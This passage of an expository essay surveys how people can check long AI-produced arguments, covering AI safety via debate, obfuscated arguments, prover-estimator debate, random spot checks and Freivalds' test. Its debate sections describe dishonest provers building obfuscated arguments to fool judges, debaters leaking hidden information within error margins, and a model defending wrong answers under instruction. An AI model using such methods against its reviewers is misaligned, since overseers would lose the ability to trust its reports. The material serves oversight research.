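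Treating a rejection as a request for clarification may take even less work. A single set of reviewers would wrongly reject about ten of the 1,000 sound steps, and the prover could explain those ten again or split them further. Referees do this when they ask an author for revisions. But a bad step also gets another chance. If each new set of reviewers has a 10 percent chance of passing a bad step, a prover that is allowed to keep rewording it has a better than even chance of getting it through within seven attempts. Someone has to limit the attempts or keep a record of them for the next reviewer to see.

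Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) took repeated judging about as far as it will go in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, with 20 discs. That takes 1,048,575 moves, and a wrong move spoils the solution. Each call to the model chose one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. If the model is right with probability p and wrong answers always agree with each other, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

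1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99 percent chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, and requiring a lead of four leaves about one in a hundred million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks remain practical. The system finished without an error. But this is the most favorable possible case, since the researchers supplied the strategy, which allows only one right move in every position.

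Voting works only if the voters' mistakes are independent. Suppose one sound step in a thousand is so unfamiliar that nearly every reviewer thinks it is wrong. A thousand-step argument then has only a 37 percent chance of containing no such step, and assigning a hundred reviewers to each step would not change that. Adding reviewers also wouldn't help with a bad step that nearly everyone finds convincing. Panko's students had this problem with their spreadsheet, as did Ought's judges when the evidence had a gap. Copies of one AI model are likely to share even more mistakes, because they learned from the same data.

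AI reviewers are getting much better at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), University of Zurich economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how well models find errors in policy-evaluation papers. In early 2025 the models found around 30 percent of the errors. In July 2026 the best one, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99 percent in a set of papers with a single error each. They tested papers rather than isolated steps, and measured false alarms with a different model. False alarms matter just as much in a thousand-step argument. A checker that finds every error but also objects to 1 percent of sound steps will reject almost every sound argument of that length, unless somebody sorts out its objections.

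### Errors that no single step shows

In the bridge example, the engineers wrote in their inspection report that the cables have lost 30 percent of their strength, but they were referring to the worst wires they tested. The load calculation is for a cable that has lost 30 percent of its strength as a whole. One reviewer checks the report and another checks the calculation, and each agrees with what they read. The reviewer at the top sees the same phrase in both places and has no reason to worry. The city then closes a bridge that may be safe, even though all three reviewers did their jobs properly.

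Small approximations can do similar damage. A reviewer might reasonably accept a step in which a quantity is 1 percent too high, but if 1,000 such errors multiply together, the final figure is about 20,000 times too high. An argument can also be circular, with a claim depending on itself through a chain of, say, forty steps. A person who sees only one step can't notice this, but a computer that has the whole argument can easily detect it.

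The natural reply is that reviewers can also check the links between steps if each link is written as a claim. The bridge argument could include the claim that the report and the calculation use "30 percent of strength" in the same sense, and a reviewer shown both passages would easily spot the mistake. Approximations can be handled in the same way if each step includes its margin of error and one more claim gives the total. This reply seems right to me, but incomplete.

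Checking that words keep the same meaning across many small steps takes a lot of work. A thousand steps form 499,500 pairs, and a word could change meaning between any two of them. A shared list of definitions reduces the work because reviewers can compare each step with the list instead of with every other step. This works for terms that people can define exactly, but less well for terms like "safe" or "reasonable". Someone also has to think of a possible confusion between two steps before anyone can check for it, because a prover that has confused two senses of a word won't list the confusion among its claims.

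Missing evidence is an even harder problem. A prover could add the claim "the argument leaves out nothing important" to the tree, but nobody can judge that claim from a small piece. In Ought's experiment, a judge would have had to read the whole film review to do so.

In a proof assistant, the author has to state every link between steps as a claim. All the steps share one set of definitions, and the software checks both the steps and how they fit together. If two contributors understand a term differently, their pieces won't combine. Strangers can therefore divide up a proof without trusting each other's judgment. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for this, where a user sets a theorem as a "mission", other people's AI agents contribute formal proofs of parts of it, and later agents build on whatever the machine has accepted. Before such agents existed, a community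 of specialists took about eighteen months to formalise a result of the mathematician Peter Scholze in the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

### Masullo's 940 pages

According to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), Alessandro Masullo began work on his draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis as Brian Conrad's graduate student at Stanford and spent about twelve years on it. He knew the draft contained many errors, considered it unfit to circulate and wanted another year to revise it. Vakil released it anyway in November 2026 and asked readers to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

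*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes a public project in which about ninety people, each with coding agents, checked Masullo's draft. They translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also traced the argument back to a single step on which everything else depends, and found that this step is equivalent to the hypothesis. McBurnett, writing ten days after the draft came out, calls this refereeing at a speed and depth that no journal could match.

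The 293 false statements are less damning than they sound. A statement is false as printed if it holds for every whole number except 1 and the author forgot to exclude 1, but that mistake is easy to fix. The author knew the draft was full of errors, so many of them could be of this kind, though McBurnett gives no breakdown.

The count also depends on how faithfully the agents translated the draft. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between getting Lean to accept some proof of a given theorem and translating a whole text so that every statement keeps its meaning. Finding errors requires the second, which is much harder. An agent that quietly alters a false statement until Lean accepts it has hidden an error, and one that misreads an ambiguous sentence may report an error that isn't there. The paper proves that resolving such ambiguities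 is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, and people can often settle what a sentence in a particular text means by asking its author.

The step equivalent to the hypothesis is a much more serious problem. Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other, so proving this step would prove the hypothesis, and the hard part remains however much of the surrounding mathematics is correct. 财联社 also reports the mathematician John Baez's summary of other readers' findings that a key calculation may be wrong, one inference fails, and the part meant to deliver the final conclusion contains only placeholder text. Conrad told reporters that the manuscript was being heavily revised.

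A reviewer who saw only that step would probably have taken it for one more technical claim. To recognise the step for what it was, the project had to connect it to the rest of the draft and prove the implication in both directions. Asking the reviewer whether the step was true wouldn't have helped either. It presumably is true, since Alpöge released his proof as a proof of the generalized hypothesis too, but Masullo's draft doesn't prove it.

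## Can an opposing AI show the reviewer where an argument fails?

In the bridge example, the inspection report and the load calculation used "30 percent of strength" in different senses. Anyone who had read both could have told the city, but each reviewer saw only one piece, and a prover that gains when the city accepts its recommendation has no reason to point out the mismatch. Debate adds a second AI system, the critic, which reads the whole argument and is rewarded if it convinces a judge that the argument is wrong. The judge is the human reviewer or a weaker model standing in for one.

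*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debates between two AI systems to train them on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Developers train both systems on these verdicts. After training, users can ask for an answer without holding a debate. The method works only if, as Irving and colleagues write, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

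Suppose the prover says that the city must close the bridge, and the critic disputes the subclaim about the cables. The prover cites the inspection report. The critic answers that the report's 30 percent figure describes the worst wires the engineers tested. The judge can settle that by reading one table, without understanding the load calculation.

A critic needs only one flaw to win, and a debater that drops its argument for a new one loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can reply that an express service takes two weeks. But if the first debater switches to Hawaii, it loses, because the second only had to show that Bali is better than Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument, so it can be short even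 when the full list of considerations is very long.

### One end point in a million

Suppose the prover's argument is a tree. Ten subclaims support the main claim, ten more support each of those, and so on for six levels. That makes 10⁶, or a million, end points, each small enough for a person to judge. At five minutes each, one judge would need about 83,000 hours, or 40 working years. In a debate, the critic picks one of the ten subclaims to dispute, the prover defends it with the ten below it, and the critic picks again. After six choices they reach a single end point, and the judge examines only that one. (One subclaim in each group can state that the other nine are enough to support the claim above, so the critic can attack an inference as well as a fact.)

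If the main claim is false, at least one of the ten subclaims below it is false, and so on down the tree, so a critic that can recognise a false subclaim at every level will reach a false end point. If the claim is true and the prover has argued honestly, every end point is true and the critic loses whichever path it takes. The judge can therefore settle the main claim by checking one end point, but only because a capable critic chose the path. If she picked at random from a million end points of which one was false, she would miss the false one 999,999 times in a million.

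Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof that is thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Because it has said "first", it can't retreat to an earlier lemma when the prover defends this one. The two sides then narrow the dispute to one inference. For example, it might be that a certain "free functor" is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows, so she can check this step without following the proof.

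Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They also worried about a debate a hundred statements long in which the judge can keep only three in mind at a time.

### The comparison with PSPACE

The theoretical case for debate comes from an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, so that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system can give H a proposed solution to check, H can also confirm correct answers in the class NP, which includes giant sudoku puzzles,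 where a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check. If two systems argue in turn about a claim q, the prover can win when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the prover can open with a statement x₀ and then answer whatever the critic replies in each round, so that H accepts at the end. Irving and colleagues point out that when the number of rounds may grow polynomially too, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Nobody could check all the possible games, but anyone who knows the rules can watch two perfect players play one game and see who wins.

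The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take more computation than any real machine has. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, but a human judge might reject a true premise that both debaters accept, because it conflicts with her beliefs. The question must be formulated exactly, and few questions about policy or medicine are. Finally, the theorem doesn't show that training will produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy.

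Under the same assumptions, the judge can catch an error by reading very little, provided that the critic can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation of s elementary steps. The prover writes down the result of every step, and the critic names one that it says is wrong. The judge reads the critic's choice, the prover's result for that step and the step's two inputs. This takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

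### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that an honest critic often can't find where an argument fails. They ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and fixed several ways to cheat, such as evasive answers and terms that changed meaning halfway through. They couldn't fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault.

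Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal what divides it. Suppose a dishonest prover says that the number is prime. The prover splits the possible divisors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The critic knows this but can't tell which one, because finding out would mean factoring the number, which nobody has done. The critic has to guess a range, and the prover splits that range into ten again. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number. The judge tries it, finds that it doesn't divide RSA-2048, and declares the prover the winner.

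Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a critic could explain to the judge why searching for divisors is a hopeless way to show that a number is prime. But they also give a method that works for any false claim F. The prover picks a statement A whose truth nobody can guess better than chance. It then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two assertions is false, but which one depends on A. The prover can split each assertion again using another such statement, which gives four assertions, exactly one of them false. After twenty rounds there are about a million assertions, only one of which is false.

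Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including questions about icebergs and a ball on a string. The honest arguments looked much the same, and some had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument tree written out. In these trees, the two debaters often disagreed only slightly about an end point, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of that point to side with the honest debater.

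A dishonest critic can claim that a sound argument surely contains a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic does about an obfuscated one. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, another who doubts it, and a sample step that looks right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish a long argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many errors to make it fail. They give examples showing that a debater can build obfuscated arguments about ordinary questions, but they don't count wrong verdicts, so their work doesn't show how often such arguments would mislead judges.

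One solution is to make the prover write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates of this kind, in which the honest side can win with a limited amount of computation. But the prover has to write every step in a form that a person could judge. In the tree above, that means all million end points, including the ones nobody will ever look at. An AI system that reached its conclusion by a much shorter route, using its own concepts, might be unable to produce such an argument.

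### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve the critic of the search. The critic becomes an *estimator*, which only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate, first published in 2025, runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
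2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these no longer fit its probability for the claim above, and the prover named the right direction, the prover gains points. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses points.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim in place of the claim.
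5. At the bottom of the tree, the human judge decides whether the last subclaim is true, and her verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator gives a 90 percent chance that the last subclaim is true, and the prover says this is too high. The prover gains 0.9 points if the judge finds the subclaim false and loses 0.1 if she finds it true. If 90 percent is correct, the prover's average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. It can gain points on average only if it has information that the estimate leaves out.

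This takes away the advantage of obfuscation. Given the ten ranges of divisors, the estimator predicts that exactly one contains a divisor and assigns each range the same probability. These probabilities are consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime. The dishonest prover can't locate the divisor either, so it can't identify a probability that is badly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer who may be unable to find a bug but can say which parts look risky and ask for more tests.

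Their guarantee covers soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for any prover strategy, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to a limit set by how often its answers are correct. Completeness means that an honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims can earn at least a certain minimum against any estimator, as long as its argument is *stable*. A prover in training should then do best by giving correct answers.

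An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two thirds of them do, then ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 1 percent chance of change in each subclaim can add up to a 10 percent chance that the conclusion changes.

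The honest prover needs a stable argument. Suppose its claim rests on ten subclaims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest estimator can repeat what the honest one said about the divisors, that exactly one of the ten is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each probability is then only ten points too low, so the prover has little to win, but together the probabilities imply that the true claim is false. The procedure can't distinguish this case from an obfuscated argument, so it rejects both. This keeps the procedure sound but makes it incomplete, because a true claim fails if the prover can't find a stable argument for it.

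This problem is worst for mathematical proofs, because one false step can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that provers could use the proof assistant Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest. An earlier version of their paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors. According to the acknowledgements, Lean also showed that Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof was incomplete.

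The guarantee has two limits that its summary omits. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This term is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee also concerns the average over many questions, which gives developers a good training signal, but a reviewer deciding about one bridge can't be sure that the verdict is right.

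### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed that last limitation with simpler rules. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one. The critic uses the structure of the argument to work out the probability of picking each subclaim, and it doesn't have to know which subclaim is false.

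In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and defends one of its statistical assumptions by saying that most published papers support it. Suppose the agent says that two thirds of them do. If there is really no majority, the agent must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those it counts as favourable. A critic that checks one of the favourable papers at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed one. If the agent instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single misdescribed paper would overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, the agent loses for relying on such a narrow margin.

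These chances correspond to the stability number ρ. If the prover's claim is false, the critic lands on a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so after d levels it catches the prover with probability at least

1/ρᵈ

In the tree with six levels, a ρ of 4 gives a single debate one chance in 4,096 of catching a false claim. To catch it with 99 percent probability, the judge would have to settle about 19,000 debates, each ending in one human judgment. That is about a fiftieth of the million end points, but still far more than one. If all ten subclaims at every level have to hold, ρ is 10 and a single debate has one chance in a million of finding a lone false end point, which is no better than picking an end point at random.

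The new guarantee holds for every question, not only on average. Each side also does best by playing honestly whatever the other side does, whereas in prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that any procedure that can only ask for human judgments one at a time needs on the order of ρᵈ of them, so no such procedure can do much better. Further improvement would require something else, such as knowing more about how the human judgments are related.

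### Framing and learning

A debater can usually choose among several true statements that would each win the debate. In the bridge debate, it might pick one that also makes the inspection company look careless. The city would make the right decision about the bridge but also think less of the company, even though the debate wasn't about the company.

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a mathematical model in which a debater reports a probability at each step and the judge rules against a report only if it is off by more than a set margin. The debater can convey information about a matter unrelated to the question by shifting its reports slightly within that margin. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the critic look for discrepancies that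 persist over many rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

This model doesn't show that debaters can lead judges to wrong decisions, because its verdicts remain correct and it measures what the debater's messages reveal, not what a person comes to believe. An impression that does no harm in one case may still influence a reviewer in the next, so the danger is greater when she decides many related questions.

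Another objection concerns training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most of the theory is about whether a debate can certify a correct answer when the debaters already know how the judge decides. Debaters in training have to learn this from her verdicts. Suppose a prover changes its answer only after losing a debate. If the critic's replies never happen to expose the prover's mistake, the prover keeps winning and never changes its wrong answer.

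Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which this happens. The critic aims to minimise its losses in the worst case, which is a prover that wins every round. All strategies do equally badly against that prover, so the critic may settle on a useless one. The actual prover then loses at most 1.5 debates on average, however long training lasts, yet at least a quarter of its answers are wrong. Judging the critic only on the rounds it could have won solves the problem in this case. In another case, opposed debaters judged this way can still be wrong half the time, whereas two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

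Mistakes by the judge can make matters worse. If debaters would make d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues designed their cases to bring out these failures, so the cases don't show what typically happens. Their debaters also cooperate and share the goal of finding the right answer. Irving and colleagues made debate adversarial because AI systems can't be assumed to have that goal, and two systems that share a reward might agree on a consistent lie.

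### Experiments with human and model judges

Most experiments on debate have hidden information from the judge instead of presenting an argument too long to read. Irving and colleagues chose this approach in 2018 because no AI system could yet out-reason people on most tasks, but researchers could easily arrange for one to know more. In their test, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and each named a digit, but one named a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a small image-recognition model, which acted as judge. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

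In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a story and could quote from it, while the judges had to answer questions about it without reading it. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of cases after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate, but more skilled consultants made them less accurate, because skill also helps a consultant defend a wrong answer.

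Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate about stories of the same kind, which the judges could not see. With debate, human judges reached 88 percent accuracy and model judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent without any arguments. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can also see the text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the debaters' quotations from it. A reviewer who already has the whole justification doesn't get that part of the benefit, because her difficulty is in judging what she reads.

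Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) came closer to the reviewer's situation by adding mathematics, programming and logic tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. They used only model judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant had to defend. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked information but gave mixed results when it didn't. Random assignment makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because half the time the consultant must defend an answer it may not have chosen. Later studies therefore often let the consultant choose its own answer, which researchers call open consultancy.

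Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability widens. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They used the results to estimate how often weaker models could oversee stronger ones, if necessary through a chain of models of intermediate strength. They measured ability on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. For a gap of that size, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three games. All the rates fell further as the gap grew.

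The most detailed study with nothing hidden is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), which used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model solved each problem and argued for its solution, a critic decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Some judges were much weaker than the models they judged. For example, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, while the model it judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5 percent.

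Debate beat open consultancy in three of the five pairings of models. It raised judges' scores, which give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 14 points for the Gemini pair and nearly 16 for a pair of Claude models. For a pair of Qwen models, the gain was between 7 and 14 points, depending on the judge's instructions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in these three pairings. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two.

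Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Neither condition held in the pairings that failed. For example, gpt-oss-20B, one of the unsuccessful judges, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With only five pairings, these conditions are a hypothesis that fits the data. If it holds for people too, stronger critics will help only judges who keep checking for themselves.

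Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When judges saw only the opening statements, they reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A single independent critique may be enough when the critic can state the flaw in one statement, for example by naming an input on which a program fails. This finding may not carry over to long arguments, because in a tree with a million end points, the later rounds lead the judge to the disputed step.

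None of these experiments used an argument of that length. The closest thing to such a test is the public check of Masullo's draft, in which AI agents acted as critics. However, people directed the agents, and no opposing system tried to defend the draft.

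## How much can a reviewer learn from checking a few steps at random?

In a debate, the critic finds the step the judge should check. A reviewer who has no critic, or doesn't trust the one she has, can pick steps herself. If she picks them at random, the prover can't steer her towards the good parts of its argument, and she can calculate how much evidence a clean result provides.

Suppose a fraction f of the steps are faulty, and the reviewer always recognises a faulty step when she reads one. Each random check then misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n checks all miss is

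(1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the steps in an argument are faulty, a reviewer needs to check 59 at random to bring the chance of picking no faulty step below 5 percent. This number doesn't depend on the argument's length. At the same fault rate, 59 random checks are as likely to hit a fault in a proof of 17 million lines as in an argument of 1,000 steps.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. To be 95 percent sure of finding a faulty step, a reviewer needs about 3/f random checks, where f is the fraction of steps that are faulty. If one step in 1,000 is faulty and she may draw the same step more than once, she needs 2,995 checks, about three times as many as reading every step once. If she never repeats a step, she still has to read 950 of the 1,000. If the Riemann proof had a single bad line, 59 random checks would have about one chance in 288,000 of finding it.

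Spot checks therefore suit conclusions that a few faults can't overturn. Suppose an AI system has measured 10,000 bolts and concludes that they have lost a tenth of their strength on average. A reviewer who remeasures 59 of them will probably notice if 500 of the figures are wrong. The reviewer may miss a handful of slightly wrong figures, but those would hardly change the average. But a single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, and a prover trying to get a false claim accepted has reason to put as few faults in its argument as possible.

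A clean sample means that widespread faults would probably have shown up, not that the argument has a 95 percent chance of being right. An argument with ten fatal errors in 1,000 steps would pass 59 random checks 55 percent of the time. These figures also assume that the reviewer notices every fault in the steps she checks. If she noticed only 30 percent of them, as the BMJ's reviewers did with major errors, she would need 199 checks instead of 59. Checking steps one at a time also would not reveal that two of them use "30 percent of strength" in different senses.

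### Adding up the evidence

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what a person who sometimes makes mistakes can conclude from a series of checks. In its running example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

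Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly. If one of 100 requirements fails, q is 0.99. Let c be the chance that she carries the check out correctly. The model makes the worst assumption about her mistakes, which is that a false claim passes every check she bungles. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pass, she divides the score by the probability that a false claim would pass that check, so a check that a false claim would rarely pass raises the score a lot. If a check fails, she rejects the claim at once. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/d, where d is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5 percent, the score has to reach 20.

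To see why this works, suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets everything she has on each check passing. Suppose also that a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.95. If the first check passes, her dollar becomes 1/0.95, or about $1.05, and if it fails, she loses everything. When the claim is false, she therefore has at most 0.95 × 1/0.95 = 1 dollar on average after the first bet. Later bets aren't in her favour either, so her average never rises above one dollar. Her chance of reaching $20 is then at most 5 percent, because if it were higher, she could stop at $20 and her average would be above one dollar.

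This reasoning holds even if the rounds aren't independent and the prover is dishonest. An AI system can adapt its answers to everything the organiser has asked so far, but the next bet is still no better than fair as long as she makes a fresh random draw. The schedule, the records and the list of requirements don't change during the review, so no answer can remove a conflict. The guarantee also holds no matter when she stops.

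The system can still make her job harder by giving accurate answers in a confusing form, so Zhang and colleagues require c to hold for the most confusing answer the system could give. An average success rate from a group of test subjects wouldn't be enough to show that this requirement is met.

The organiser can follow up something suspicious in some rounds instead of drawing at random, provided that she decides beforehand how often to draw at random and gives each pass correspondingly less weight. In the schedule example, with 100 requirements, a c of 0.9 and a tolerated risk of 5 percent, she needs 332 passes if every round uses a random draw and 1,663 if only one round in five does. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker in either case.

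### The cost to true claims

Because one failed check ends the review, a true claim has to survive every round. In each round the AI system must give an adequate answer and the person must carry out the check correctly. If the system always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is cⁿ. Suppose a false claim would fail 5 percent of correctly run checks, and the reviewer tolerates a 5 percent risk of accepting one. The model then gives these results:

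| Chance of running a check correctly (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |

A reviewer who makes one mistake in a hundred checks is very reliable by the standards of the reading experiments, yet under the model an honest prover is guaranteed only slightly better than even odds of having a true claim accepted. This guarantee is pessimistic, since a reviewer who makes a mistake while checking a true claim will sometimes accept it anyway, but nobody can rely on that without knowing what kinds of mistakes she makes.

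More checks aren't always better, because each one lowers the chance of accepting a true claim as well as a false one. The tolerated risk of accepting a false claim sets a minimum number of checks, and the tolerated risk of rejecting a true one sets a maximum. With strong checks, the minimum is below the maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a false claim fails a correctly run check four times in five, and the reviewer starts at 98.5 percent reliability and slowly tires. Any review of between two and eleven checks then keeps false acceptances below 10 percent and false rejections below 20 percent. With weak checks, the minimum can exceed the maximum, and then no number of checks is guaranteed to meet both limits. Allowing repeated attempts would get some rejected true claims accepted, but it would also help false claims, and the guarantee covers only one review of one claim.

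Zhang and colleagues have simulated their procedure with one AI model defending an answer and another questioning it, but they haven't tried it on people. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 hard science questions, 93.5 percent of the answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right, compared with 51.1 percent of the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, it succeeded in 6 percent of runs, or 9 percent when they also told it to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model.

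On 513 harder questions, Haiku's acceptance was not a useful sign that an answer was right. Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong first answers without change and only 25 percent of the right ones. A stronger pair, with Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning GPT-5.5, did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 37 percent of the wrong answers and 73 percent of the right ones. In all these runs, the questioning model chose what to challenge and when to accept an answer. It made no random draws and kept no score, so the results don't test the guarantee, but they suggest that a questioner too weak for the questions can accept answers more or less at random.

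### Checks that a single fault can't escape

Spot checks often miss rare faults because one bad step affects only one place. For some problems, a reviewer can instead use a check that depends on every part of the answer. The classic example is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

Suppose A and B are matrices (grids of numbers), each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, because each of the million entries in the product combines a row of A with a column of B, which takes 1,000 multiplications. If an AI system says that the product is C, and one entry of C is wrong, a reviewer who recalculates one entry at random has a one in a million chance of finding the error.

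In Freivalds' check, the reviewer picks a random column t of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by t. This takes at most three million multiplications. The two final columns always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere.

To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C, and suppose that the entry of D in row j and column k is not zero. The two results agree in row j only if row j of D, multiplied by t, gives zero. If all the other random digits are held fixed, changing the digit in position k from 0 to 1 changes this total by the nonzero entry, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero. The two values are equally likely, so the check exposes the error at least half the time.

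One such check has at least a 50 percent chance of detecting a single wrong entry, and twenty would miss a wrong answer less than once in a million times. With the effort of one check, the reviewer could instead recalculate about 3,000 entries, which would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues use Freivalds' check to show when several small checks work better than one large one. They imagine a reviewer with an arithmetic tool who has to check the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. They assume that she would multiply the matrices correctly 93.8 percent of the time, so she might accept a wrong answer with probability 6.2 percent, above their 5 percent limit. If she instead runs Freivalds' check five times, that probability falls to 3.3 percent, and she accepts a correct answer at least 91 percent of the time. Four checks would not meet the limit, and with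 six she would reject too many correct answers.

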